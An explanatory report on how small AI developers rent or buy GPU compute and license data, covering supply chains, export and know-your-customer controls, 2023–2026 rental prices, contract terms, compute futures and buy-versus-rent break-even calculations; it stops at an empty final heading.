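# How small AI developers acquire compute, chips and data, and how suppliers control access

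## What small AI developers buy, and who sells it

Small AI developers are companies and research groups that train or adapt AI models but lack the credit and buying volume of the largest laboratories and cloud companies. They need computing power (compute) and training data, and few can produce either on their own. Compute comes from accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic. Most accelerators in this market are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 and the newer B200 and B300.

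VentureBeat reported that Arcee AI, an American company that releases its models for anyone to download, committed $20 million to a single 33-day training run in early 2026, when it had raised just under $50 million in total. That May, Anthropic, one of the largest laboratories, announced that it would spend tens of billions of dollars on capacity leased from its competitor xAI, according to Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*. Both companies need the same kind of chip. Arcee was not unusual in committing so much of its funding. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, know of several companies that have spent over 80% of their initial funding on GPUs.

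### Three typical jobs

The cheapest job is to adapt a model that someone else has trained. The developer takes a model with published weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts) and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on the developer's own examples. One server, normally with eight GPUs, is often enough, though memory tends to be the limit. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Eight Nvidia cards of 80 gigabytes each hold only 640 gigabytes, while eight of AMD's MI300X cards, at 192 gigabytes each, hold 1,536. Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a claim by TensorWave, which sells access to AMD chips, that some of its clients have fine-tuned models of more than 400 billion parameters on one such AMD server. Fine-tuning every parameter needs several times the memory of the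 model itself, so these clients presumably updated only a small part of the model.

Training a model from scratch takes a cluster, meaning many GPUs joined by a fast network to work on one job. Each GPU processes its share of the text, and then all of them exchange the resulting corrections before the next step begins, so one slow connection delays the rest. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that most of the clusters specialist GPU clouds were installing in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 as the common sizes.

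Arcee's Trinity models fit that range. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller models, of 6 and 26 billion parameters, which the team trained on 512 H200 GPUs, using 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. The team also used these runs to test the data, software and design for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that it then trained on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300 GPUs. These tests mattered because the team had limited time and compute, and stable training was a key concern in the design.

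Suppliers price all of this in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. If all 2,048 of Arcee's GPUs ran for the full 33 days, the run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours. At the reported $20 million, that is roughly $12 per GPU-hour, several times the $2 or so that an older H100 rented for in mid-2026. A B300 is much faster and rents for more, but the difference is large enough that the $20 million probably paid for other things as well.

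The third job is inference, which means serving a finished model to users. The number of GPUs needed depends on traffic, and the bill continues for as long as people use the product. Design choices made before training affect that bill. For example, Trinity Large uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation per token, although all 400 billion must still be held in memory. A developer that both trains and serves a model may therefore want a large cluster for a month and then a handful of servers for years, while suppliers would rather sell the large cluster for years.

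### From chip designer to developer

Nvidia designs its GPUs but does not manufacture them. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it contracts with foundries such as TSMC and Samsung for silicon wafers, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble and test the products.

Nvidia then sells to what it calls direct customers, many of which are server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations). Nvidia's *Segment Information* also lists cloud companies and AI model makers as direct customers. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro puts eight GPUs into a chassis with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, then sells the machine to its operator, sometimes through a dealer.

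The operator needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, which it often does not own. In a colocation contract, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the servers. CoreWeave, the largest specialist GPU cloud, operated from 49 data centers in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026). Fluidstack, a smaller company, had five US sites and owned none of the buildings, and Google had guaranteed the leases. The landlord has a contract with the cloud company but normally has none with the developer whose model runs on the machines.

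Cloud companies then rent out the servers. Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while neoclouds mainly rent out GPUs. Neoclouds grew quickly in 2023, when the hyperscalers ran short of GPUs and startups were stuck on waiting lists. Nvidia helped by allocating scarce chips to the newcomers. Activant Capital attributes this to self-interest, since a supplier with many mid-sized customers can keep its prices up more easily than one that depends on a few giants, particularly if those giants are designing their own chips. By November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) was tracking 209 GPU rental providers, including hyperscalers and marketplaces.

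Rental contracts vary in length and in how much of the provider's own software comes with the machine. The contract term, the time for which the renter commits to pay, runs from an hour to about five years. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives a weighted average of about five years for its committed contracts, under which customers pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. The company also sells access on demand. In a bare metal rental, the customer gets whole servers without any of the provider's software. Burch and Margulies call bare metal the most popular way to buy compute in 2026, because AI companies would rather bring their own software than pay extra for someone else's. Bare metal also makes it harder for the provider to see what the customer is doing.

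A small developer may never deal with the company that operates its GPUs. Patel and Nishball describe a layer of brokers, platforms and aggregators that own no GPUs. Some find a cluster for a client and take a cut, and others run marketplaces where many owners list their machines. The buyer cannot always see how large the cut is. Some of the larger neoclouds also take capacity from smaller ones and sell it under their own name, although Burch and Margulies expect the larger firms to stop once they have built enough of their own. Some venture capital firms have set up clusters for the companies they invest in.

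Credit explains much of this layering. Lenders who finance a neocloud look past it to the customers who have promised to pay. A Fortune 500 customer makes a loan easy to approve and a young startup makes it hard. So the established neoclouds prefer large, creditworthy customers, and Burch and Margulies find that small buyers end up paying higher rates to small providers, often the only ones that will serve them. (The next section takes up the prices.)

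Arcee AI also rented through a specialist, Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters. *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model's public description, names Prime Intellect as "compute partner". A developer that rents from a reseller is generally at least four contracts away from Nvidia: Nvidia sells to a server maker, the server maker to a neocloud, the neocloud to the reseller, and the reseller to the developer. A distributor in the chain adds a fifth contract.

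### From rights holder to dataset

The chain for data is usually shorter. It starts with a rights holder, such as a publisher or a photo agency, or with a collector that gathers pages from the public web or pays people to write and label examples. A vendor buys or licenses this material, removes duplicates and junk, and licenses the result to developers. Developers can also skip the vendor, as Arcee did when it used part of C4, a free collection of web text, to build the component that splits text into tokens. For the main training corpus, a mixture of curated web text and synthetic text (text written by a model), Arcee worked with DatologyAI, a specialist company whose staff co-wrote the technical report.

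Suppliers have less control over data they have delivered than over compute they rent out. A dataset is a file, so once the vendor delivers it, the developer can copy it and the vendor cannot switch it off. The vendor has to rely on its contract and on finding out about breaches. A rented GPU stays in the supplier's data center, and the supplier can cut off access in the middle of a job. A GPU that a developer buys outright is more like a dataset, because the supplier no longer holds it.

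### Who, how much and for what purpose

An access control is a rule or technical measure that determines who may buy or use something, how much of it, or for what purpose. US export law has examples of all three. Some access controls are laws, and others are a supplier's own terms.

According to NVIDIA's report, exporters have needed a license since October 2023 to supply the H100 and other chips above certain performance thresholds to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same rule applies to companies from the other countries in "Country Group D:5", a US list of countries under arms embargo.

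A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips applies once a data center gives such a company more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing power summed over chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Arcee is American, so the limit does not apply to it, but its clusters show that the limit falls within the range of sizes that small developers rent. Its 512 H200s would be below the limit and its 2,048 B300s far above it.

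In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned foreign companies about training AI models for customers from the embargoed countries. If a model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, the department could add the company that trained it to the Entity List, its list of restricted parties. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the policy.

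The questions get harder to answer in that order. A supplier can identify a customer from company documents, at least when they are accurate, and can meter GPU-hours. To learn what a job is for, the supplier would mostly need the customer's code and data, which it normally does not see.

Governments want such controls for several reasons, which do not all call for the same rule. The oldest in this field is to prevent military use by rival states. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that the US chip restrictions of 2022 and 2023 aimed at items that China could use for military modernization. Controls on nationality and ownership suit that aim fairly well. Governments also fear that a capable model could help criminals or terrorists break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Controls on nationality and ownership do not help much here, because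 such people could live anywhere. Nor do limits on quantity, because adapting an existing model may take only one server.

The remaining reason is oversight of very large training runs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that governments depend largely on AI companies' own reports, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. The most advanced models need thousands to tens of thousands of GPUs in one place. Few companies can supply that many, and those that can already keep usage records for billing. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that compute providers keep records, verify customers and, in some cases, refuse service, but they would apply these measures only to the largest customers.

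By a rough calculation, a small developer is far below that level. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.3 × 10^24 operations for Trinity Large, Arcee's largest run. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a US rule of January 2025 that would have controlled exports of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more, about 75 times as many. The government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

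Suppliers have their own reasons for checking customers. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center operator that already serves companies covered by the rule risks losing access to future chips if it does not get a license in time. Many of the questions a supplier asks a new customer are about whether the customer can pay rather than about safety.

### A customer's customer

The arrangements that let small developers into the market, sometimes at lower prices, often put an intermediary between the supplier and the user. A reseller can commit to a thousand GPUs for two years and rent them out in small lots by the week. Several developers can also form a pool, whose operator signs for one cluster on their behalf. In both cases the supplier contracts with one customer, runs its know-your-customer check (verifying who a customer is and who owns it) on that customer, and may meter only the total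 usage.

This was a smaller legal problem when the law mainly covered chip sales. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The new rule covers access through intermediaries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) summarizes chip sellers' duty as knowing their customer's customer.

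An intermediary does not necessarily make the checks worse. A pool operator that admits twelve members after meeting each of them probably knows more about the end users, the people running the jobs, than a hyperscaler knows about a stranger who signs up with a credit card. But this helps the supplier only if the operator keeps records and is willing to share them. A reseller has a commercial reason not to share them, because a supplier that learns who the end users are can offer to serve them directly.

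## Renting compute: contracts, prices and who is served first

What a developer pays per GPU-hour, and whether a provider will deal with it at all, depends largely on how long it is willing to commit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market study from spring 2026, divides rentals into contracts of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and contracts of four to five years. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells price data and also helps buyers find GPUs. It sees many private deals as a result, but it has a commercial interest in the market it describes.)

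### Contracts by length

Rentals of under three months include on-demand rental, in which the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, and spot rental, in which the provider sells spare capacity that it can take back at short notice. These short rentals suit a developer that needs one server for a week of fine-tuning. Providers often use them to sell leftover capacity, although many, such as Runpod and Lambda, focus on flexible rentals.

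Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods. When demand rises, servers fill up first, and prices jump only once providers expect the servers to stay full. By early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had some were keeping it. Spot prices respond faster to demand, and some Amazon customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200s.

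Providers and customers negotiate longer contracts privately. Startups and smaller AI laboratories mostly sign for one to three years. The largest buyers also sign contracts of this length when their own clusters are not enough, so SemiAnalysis treats the one-year price as the most sensitive sign of a shortage.

The largest laboratories dominate the four- and five-year contracts. One deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These deals are very often bare metal, and the laboratory has a say in how the provider designs the cluster. A hyperscaler commonly signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to the laboratory, taking a share of the revenue in return for the use of its credit rating.

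Small developers have no part in these deals, but when a large laboratory renews its lease on an old H100 cluster, those chips do not return to the market. In early 2026 some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some extended them into 2028. SemiAnalysis found that even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to rent, and half of the providers it asked were sold out.

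### The price record

For a small developer, the most useful price series is probably SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transaction data, including a few deals it arranges itself. The prices below are per GPU-hour and come from SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite in the last column combines the survey with prices the firm collects every hour from clouds and marketplaces.

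| Period | On-demand H100 | One-year H100 contract | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| First quarter of 2024 | – | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
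| April 2026 | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | – |

SemiAnalysis's headline prices, which are the midpoints of these ranges, rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In March a buyer at the top of the range paid 35% more than one at the bottom. The one-year prices assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, so a developer that cannot would presumably pay more.

Prices kept rising. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says they rose 60% over the past year, citing SemiAnalysis. Starting from $1.70, that would put the one-year price at about $2.72.

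This reversed a long decline. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), H100 rents had fallen by about 70% from a peak of more than $8, and an index from the data company Silicon Data stood at $2.10 that December. Rents then rose, although many observers had expected them to fall further once the faster Blackwell chips (the B200 and its relatives) arrived. AI agents and image and video generators used far more compute than before, while a steep rise in memory prices made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon planned clusters. By August 2026 Silicon Data's H100 index was close to $3, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The two firms compile their indexes separately, so the direction of H100 prices is fairly certain.

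The price record for other chips is shorter, and its sources disagree more. In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published price changes since January, using data from Ornn, which brokers GPU capacity and publishes a price index. a16z has a stake in the subject because its crypto fund led Ornn's $33 million seed round in June, according to Newcomer. Asianet Newsable reports that prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and 35% for the H100. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111%, 73% and 54% for the same chips.

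Asianet Newsable's article also gives the 143% figure, but as the largest percentage by which any chip's rent exceeded what steady depreciation over six years would predict. One of the two outlets may have confused the two measures. In both versions, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled.

Ornn tracks short-term prices, which moved very differently from one-year contract prices. iXBT notes that short-term H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while one-year H100 contract prices were climbing. The B200 then rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz, so a developer that waited those six weeks would have paid more than twice as much for the same job. Silicon Data shows the B200 rising by less than a fifth, from just under $5 in January to $5.50 to $5.80 in August. The size of the B200's increase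 depends heavily on the index and the starting date.

### Why posted prices mislead

Online prices for renting an H100 vary widely. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes a median on-demand price of $7.89 an hour at hyperscalers and $4.17 at specialist GPU clouds. Runpod charged $3.29, and the median on the marketplace Vast.ai was $2.00, with some machines at $1.33. Akash Network, which also runs a marketplace, cites a median of $3.38 across many providers in August 2026, along with $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300.

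Large customers negotiate unpublished prices, so most GPU rental does not happen at the posted rates. Posted prices also lag the market. SemiAnalysis's composite, which relies partly on them, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by 38%. On-demand H100s were sold out for the last two of those months, so a small developer could have seen a stable price online but found no machine available to rent.

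The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes a fragmented compute market in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). It says that buyers and sellers mostly set prices in opaque private deals, and that some published price series are based wholly or partly on rates posted by providers. A provider could therefore move such a series by changing its own price list.

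### Why small buyers come last

Small buyers often pay higher rates, but the lenders that finance neoclouds prefer large, creditworthy customers. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) explains that a neocloud typically borrows 70–80% of the cost of its GPUs, and that lenders want a five-year contract signed or guaranteed by a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating, with most losing interest if there isn't one.

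A neocloud that wants to serve many small customers on short contracts has to borrow without such a guarantee. In SemiAnalysis's model, this raises its interest rate from 5.62% to about 10% and cuts its pretax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Smaller neoclouds pay even higher rates. The model puts the rent for a GB300 at $6.75 per GPU-hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. Short contracts can therefore be very profitable while prices stay high, but the neocloud carries the risk that prices fall, which its lenders do not want to share.

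Because demand exceeded supply, providers moved part of their risk to customers. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that toward the end of 2025 CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and increased the minimum contract for smaller customers from one year to three. Cloud providers often ask for up to 30% of the contract's value upfront, according to Hindustan Times, and some want a guarantor who will pay if the startup cannot. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those demanded as much as 100% in advance. A prepayment that large can cover the cluster's whole cost, in which case the customer has in effect financed the provider's hardware.

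These terms are particularly awkward for startups. A venture-funded startup may have plenty of cash but would rather rent a large cluster briefly, show results and raise more money. Companies that serve models to users are even more wary of long commitments because they cannot predict their traffic. Nishball and colleagues find that such companies refuse to sign for more than a year and would rather go without the compute.

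Minimum orders exclude some developers regardless of their credit. *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (The Information, April 2026) reported that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers, and that even startups with prominent investors were struggling. According to Exame (2026), a customer that wanted Blackwell chips from Microsoft had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, or 8.76 million GPU-hours. At the April price of $4.08 per hour on Ornn's index for Blackwell chips, that minimum order would cost about $36 million, which is most of the money Arcee had ever raised.

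Microsoft also ranked its customers, giving priority to the 1,000 or so that spent the most on its cloud. Longport's *算力 “阶级森严”* describes a bottom tier of smaller businesses that deal with resellers such as CDW rather than Microsoft. The wait was weeks to months even for older Nvidia chips. Pay-as-you-go customers could lose access if their servers sat idle for a few hours.

There is a case for the rule against idle servers. Exame cites a report that 95% of the GPU capacity in thousands of organizations was idle, partly because companies had bought more than they needed for fear of losing access later. The report is by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills. If it is even roughly right, hoarding made the shortage worse. But the rule is harder on small developers than on companies with steady traffic, because small developers often work in bursts, with pauses to examine results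 and fix code.

In 2026 Nvidia began to offer neoclouds a backstop, a promise to rent their GPUs at a set price if nobody else does. Nvidia gains from having many mid-sized customers. Nishball and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with a floor of $3.68 per GPU-hour in the first year. If the neocloud rents its GB300s to customers for $6.75, it keeps the first $3.68 and shares the remaining $3.07 with Nvidia. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52 in total.

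If no customers come, the neocloud earns roughly nothing but can still repay its loan, which is enough for the lender. The neocloud can then offer contracts of a year or less. The program typically runs for six years and was new in mid-2026, so its effect on what small developers can rent is still uncertain.

### An example: 120 GPUs for two months

Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 a startup in the Y Combinator accelerator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. (Y Combinator has since set up a cluster for its startups.) The article does not specify the type of GPU, but the March 2026 price of H100s gives an idea of the problem.

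Running 120 GPUs for two months takes about 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $412,000 at $2.35 each. But that price requires a one-year commitment, and 120 GPUs cost about $2.47 million for the year. The 30% prepayment is about $741,000, which is already more than the $412,000 for two months. If the team leaves the cluster idle for the other ten months, it pays about $14 for each GPU-hour it uses.

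A prepayment of 30% of a year's rent equals 3.6 months' rent, so it exceeds the cost of any job shorter than that, whatever the price of the chip. On a three-year contract, the prepayment equals almost 11 months' rent. If the one-year price has since risen to $2.72, the job costs $477,000 and the prepayment is $858,000.

A short rental would be much cheaper, even at a high hourly price. The two months would cost about $592,000 at the median posted price of $3.38 per GPU-hour, and less than $1.4 million at the hyperscalers' $7.89. But it is hard to find a provider that will rent out 120 GPUs on one fast network for only two months. If the contract allows it, the team could also sign for a year and sublet the remaining time, but it would need to find tenants and would lose money if rents fell.

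### Marketplaces, brokers and credits

Marketplaces are often the cheapest option for small jobs. Vast.ai, for example, has low prices because it auctions spare capacity from independent data centers. This works well for fine-tuning on one server but less well for a 120-GPU job, because machines that belong to different owners in different buildings do not share a fast network.

For jobs of that size, a developer can go to a broker. San Francisco Compute inspects data centers and rents out their capacity to customers ranging from small startups to Nvidia. Its chief technology officer travels widely to find unused GPUs. At one promising site in rural America, the servers were in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Ornn supplies capacity from neoclouds and data centers to startups on short-term contracts. In November 2026, Ornn was raising money at a valuation of up to about $1 billion,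 according to Newcomer.

Some investors do the broker's work themselves. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, has a small team that tracks GPU availability and contract terms for the companies it funds. The team sometimes tells providers about a startup before the firm has decided to invest, so that capacity will be available if it does. Other firms offer to guarantee their startups' contracts, which addresses the credit problem directly. Only companies that have attracted such an investor can get either kind of help.

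Startups can also get cloud credits, which are free balances to spend on a cloud company's services. Credits require no prepayment, but they may buy less compute than the same sum in cash. At a hyperscaler's median posted price, $100,000 in credits would pay for about 12,700 H100-hours, or one eight-GPU server for 66 days. At the one-year contract price, $100,000 in cash would buy more than three times as many hours. Credits also give a startup little priority in a shortage. Longport reports that Microsoft applied its rule on idle servers even to startups using credits.

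Other developers settle for weaker providers. Hindustan Times describes startups that, out of desperation, sign with unreliable companies, some of which lack proper security. Poor infrastructure can cancel out a low price. For example, a cluster at $2.00 per GPU-hour that loses a quarter of its time to faults costs $2.67 per useful hour. Poor security could expose the developer's model weights and data to theft. A signed commitment also does not guarantee GPUs. Arcee secured capital and computing capacity from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data center was late.

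### Compute futures

A future is a contract whose value follows a price, and companies use futures to protect themselves against changes in that price. In August 2026, CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, announced futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes, with each contract representing a month's rent for one GPU (CME Group, 2026). The team in the example could buy 240 contracts, covering 120 GPUs for two months, well before its training run. If the index then rose from $2.35 to $2.72, the futures would gain about $65,000, enough to cover the increase in rent. If the index fell, lower rent would offset the team's loss on the futures.

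CME planned to launch compute futures on October 5, but the CFTC has not let it. The agency asked for public comments in August, partly because it doubted that compute is standardized enough for a futures market and worried that a few dominant providers could manipulate the price. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market operator, already offered a similar product. In September the agency extended its review to November 9, according to Eastmoney's *CFTC延长审查期限，算力期货上市受阻* (2026). It then added at least another 60 days. Trading is expected to begin in early 2027 at the soonest, according to UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which relays a Financial Times report.

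Compute futures came sooner in Europe. On December 3, 2026, Compute Desk, which publishes GPU price indexes, announced the first compute futures on an EU-regulated exchange, in Cyprus (Compute Desk, 2026). They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, and settle in cash against indexes that Compute Desk builds from private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. Only professional participants admitted as members of the exchange can trade them directly, so most small developers would need a member to trade for them.

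Even a developer that could trade these futures would still have to find a provider and meet its terms, because the futures pay out money, not GPUs. An index of bulk deals also does not necessarily follow the price of the small, short rental that the developer needs to insure. The futures may do more for neoclouds, by insuring them against falling rents. If lenders accept that insurance in place of a customer on a five-year contract, more neoclouds could afford to offer short contracts.

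## Buying chips outright

A developer that owns its servers does not depend on a cloud company that might give the GPUs to a larger customer, but it has to wait for delivery, find somewhere to run the servers and accept that they may lose value quickly. Some developers have little choice but to buy. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) describes Armory, an Indian defense company that cannot use shared servers for security reasons, and CynLr, a robotics company that has to wire its computers directly to its robots because a delayed signal could let an arm hit a wall.

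### Ordering and hosting a server

A small developer usually orders from a server maker, distributor or reseller rather than from Nvidia. Nvidia publishes no list price for data-center GPUs, and quotes vary with the version and order size. *NVIDIA H100 Price in India (2026)* (2026), by the GPU rental company ZenoCloud, found published prices of ₹2.3–3.5 million (about $24,000–36,000) for one H100 in October. Taxes can change how sellers' prices compare. An 18% import tax, which ZenoCloud considers the likely rate, would add ₹4.5 million to the price of a ₹25 million server.

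Indian founders and investors told Rediff that GPUs take three to four months to be delivered. Juspay, a payments company, had the money for more GPUs but expected to wait three to six months for suppliers to allocate them. One cause of the delays is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it at scale, and by the end of 2025 Micron and SK Hynix had committed their supply for 2026. Some startups now order GPUs before they need them, which protects them against delays but makes them more likely to buy the wrong number.

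Warranty terms vary by seller. Replacement time for a faulty part can matter as much as the length of the warranty, because one failed GPU can stop a job that uses all eight in a server, and a warranty does not normally cover the lost time. AceCloud, which rents out GPUs, allows 10% of the purchase price per year for maintenance and spare parts in its estimate of ownership costs.

Most small buyers would put the server in a colocation center, which must be able to power and cool it. Eight H100s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, and the rest of the server adds to that. Older data centers were built for about 20 kilowatts per rack (a cabinet of servers), so they can house such a server but not Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 racks, which draw 120–140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Juspay's chief operating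 officer told Rediff that outside India, hyperscalers have already reserved most data-center space and power. A buyer therefore needs to secure a place for the server before ordering it. Networking several servers into a cluster costs at least ₹50 lakh more, according to an estimate cited by ZenoCloud.

### When buying is cheaper

Buying is cheaper than renting when

*P* − *S* + *C* < *R* × *H*

*P* is the purchase price, including tax and delivery. *S* is what the developer gets from reselling the hardware. *C* is the total running cost until the sale, including power, cooling, rack space, repairs, staff and any interest. *R* is the rental price per GPU-hour, and *H* is the number of GPU-hours that the developer uses and would otherwise have rented. Idle hours do not count toward *H*, but the owner still pays most of the running costs during them.

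In December 2026, an eight-GPU H100 server cost ₹2.5–4 crore and on-demand rental cost ₹379–596 an hour, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. The hourly price is almost certainly for one GPU, although Mint's wording suggests it is for the whole server. ZenoCloud, which Mint cites for the purchase price, quotes hourly rates per GPU, as does E2E Networks' *Rent NVIDIA H100 GPU*, where rates start at ₹362. If ₹379–596 covered all eight GPUs, each would rent for $0.49–0.77 an hour, far below any normal price.

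Renting eight GPUs therefore costs ₹3,032–4,768 an hour, or about ₹22–35 lakh for a month of 730 hours. If the cheapest server is compared with the cheapest rental, and the most expensive server with the most expensive rental, the purchase price equals 11 to 12 months of rent at constant use. A developer that pays ₹4 crore for a server it could have rented at the lowest rate needs 18 months to break even.

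Mint puts power and cooling at ₹1.5–2 lakh a month. The table adds this cost and then AceCloud's 10% for maintenance. It assumes the server has no resale value and that running costs stay the same when the server is idle. The second assumption slightly overstates the power bill at 40% use.

| Costs included | Break-even at constant use | Break-even at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price only | 11–12 months | 28–29 months |
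| With power and cooling | 12 months | 34 months |
| With maintenance as well | 13–14 months | 47 months |

Even these figures leave out rack space, staff and interest. The on-demand price is also a poor comparison for a developer that would use the server constantly, because the developer could sign a longer rental. ZenoCloud found a 12-month rate of ₹219 per GPU-hour in October. At that rate, the purchase price alone equals 20 to 31 months of rent.

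At 40% use, whether the developer breaks even depends on the resale price. If it keeps the server for three years, with the running costs in the table, it needs to sell the server for just under a quarter of what it paid, or about ₹60 lakh for a ₹2.5 crore machine.

### What a used GPU is worth

Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. Under the straight-line method, a server with a six-year life loses one-sixth of its purchase price each year and is worth half that price after three years. If the ₹2.5 crore server sold at that value, it would bring in ₹1.25 crore, and buying would beat renting by about ₹65 lakh even at 40% use.

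In October 2026 a16z compared actual chip rents with the rents that six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. According to Asianet Newsable, it found that actual rents were 9% to 143% higher, depending on the chip. For example, a chip that rented for $4.00 when new would rent for $2.00 after three years under that schedule, while a16z's range would put it between $2.18 and $4.86. This example relies on Asianet's reading of the percentages, but iXBT treats them as price rises.

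Long contracts for old chips also suggest that they keep their value. CoreWeave has rented out A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, until 2029, and its chief executive said that prices for older chips were at or above their level of years ago. Tom's Hardware attributes part of this to CoreWeave's older halls, which cannot power or cool the newest racks, so the company loses little by leaving A100s in them. That reason does not apply to a small developer that needs to sell one server.

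Reselling a chip requires a buyer with power, cooling and staff. Princeton CITP argues that the companies that have these are mostly the ones that would be selling, so a glut would leave few buyers. New chips also do more work per watt, so where electricity is limited, an operator can earn more by replacing a working old chip than by continuing to run it. Princeton CITP expected Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomical at any rent. H100 rents rose in 2026 instead, but the argument could still hold once supply catches up with demand.

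MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that old GPUs are valuable because coding agents and other new products have created demand for them, and that nobody knows whether more such products will follow. Estimates of a chip's useful life therefore vary. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the hyperscalers assume five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry argued for two or three. Blockworks also cites an estimate that AI compute outside China earned $25 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $21 billion to depreciation. That left only $4 billion for electricity, staff and interest.

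ZenoCloud cites a price tracker that put resale prices for H100 cards at $25,000–35,000 in October 2026, down from more than $40,000 in early 2025. The tracker forecasts that a $30,000 card will sell for $10,000–15,000 within 18 months. If prices kept falling at that rate for three years, the card would be worth 11% to 25% of its original price. The developer in the example needs just under 25%, so it would break even only at the top of that range.

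The assumed useful life of a chip can determine whether buying or renting looks cheaper. AceCloud concludes that renting an H200 is about 21% cheaper than owning one, but it writes off the full purchase price in 12 months. Spreading the same costs over three years makes owning about half as expensive as renting.

### Loans and investors

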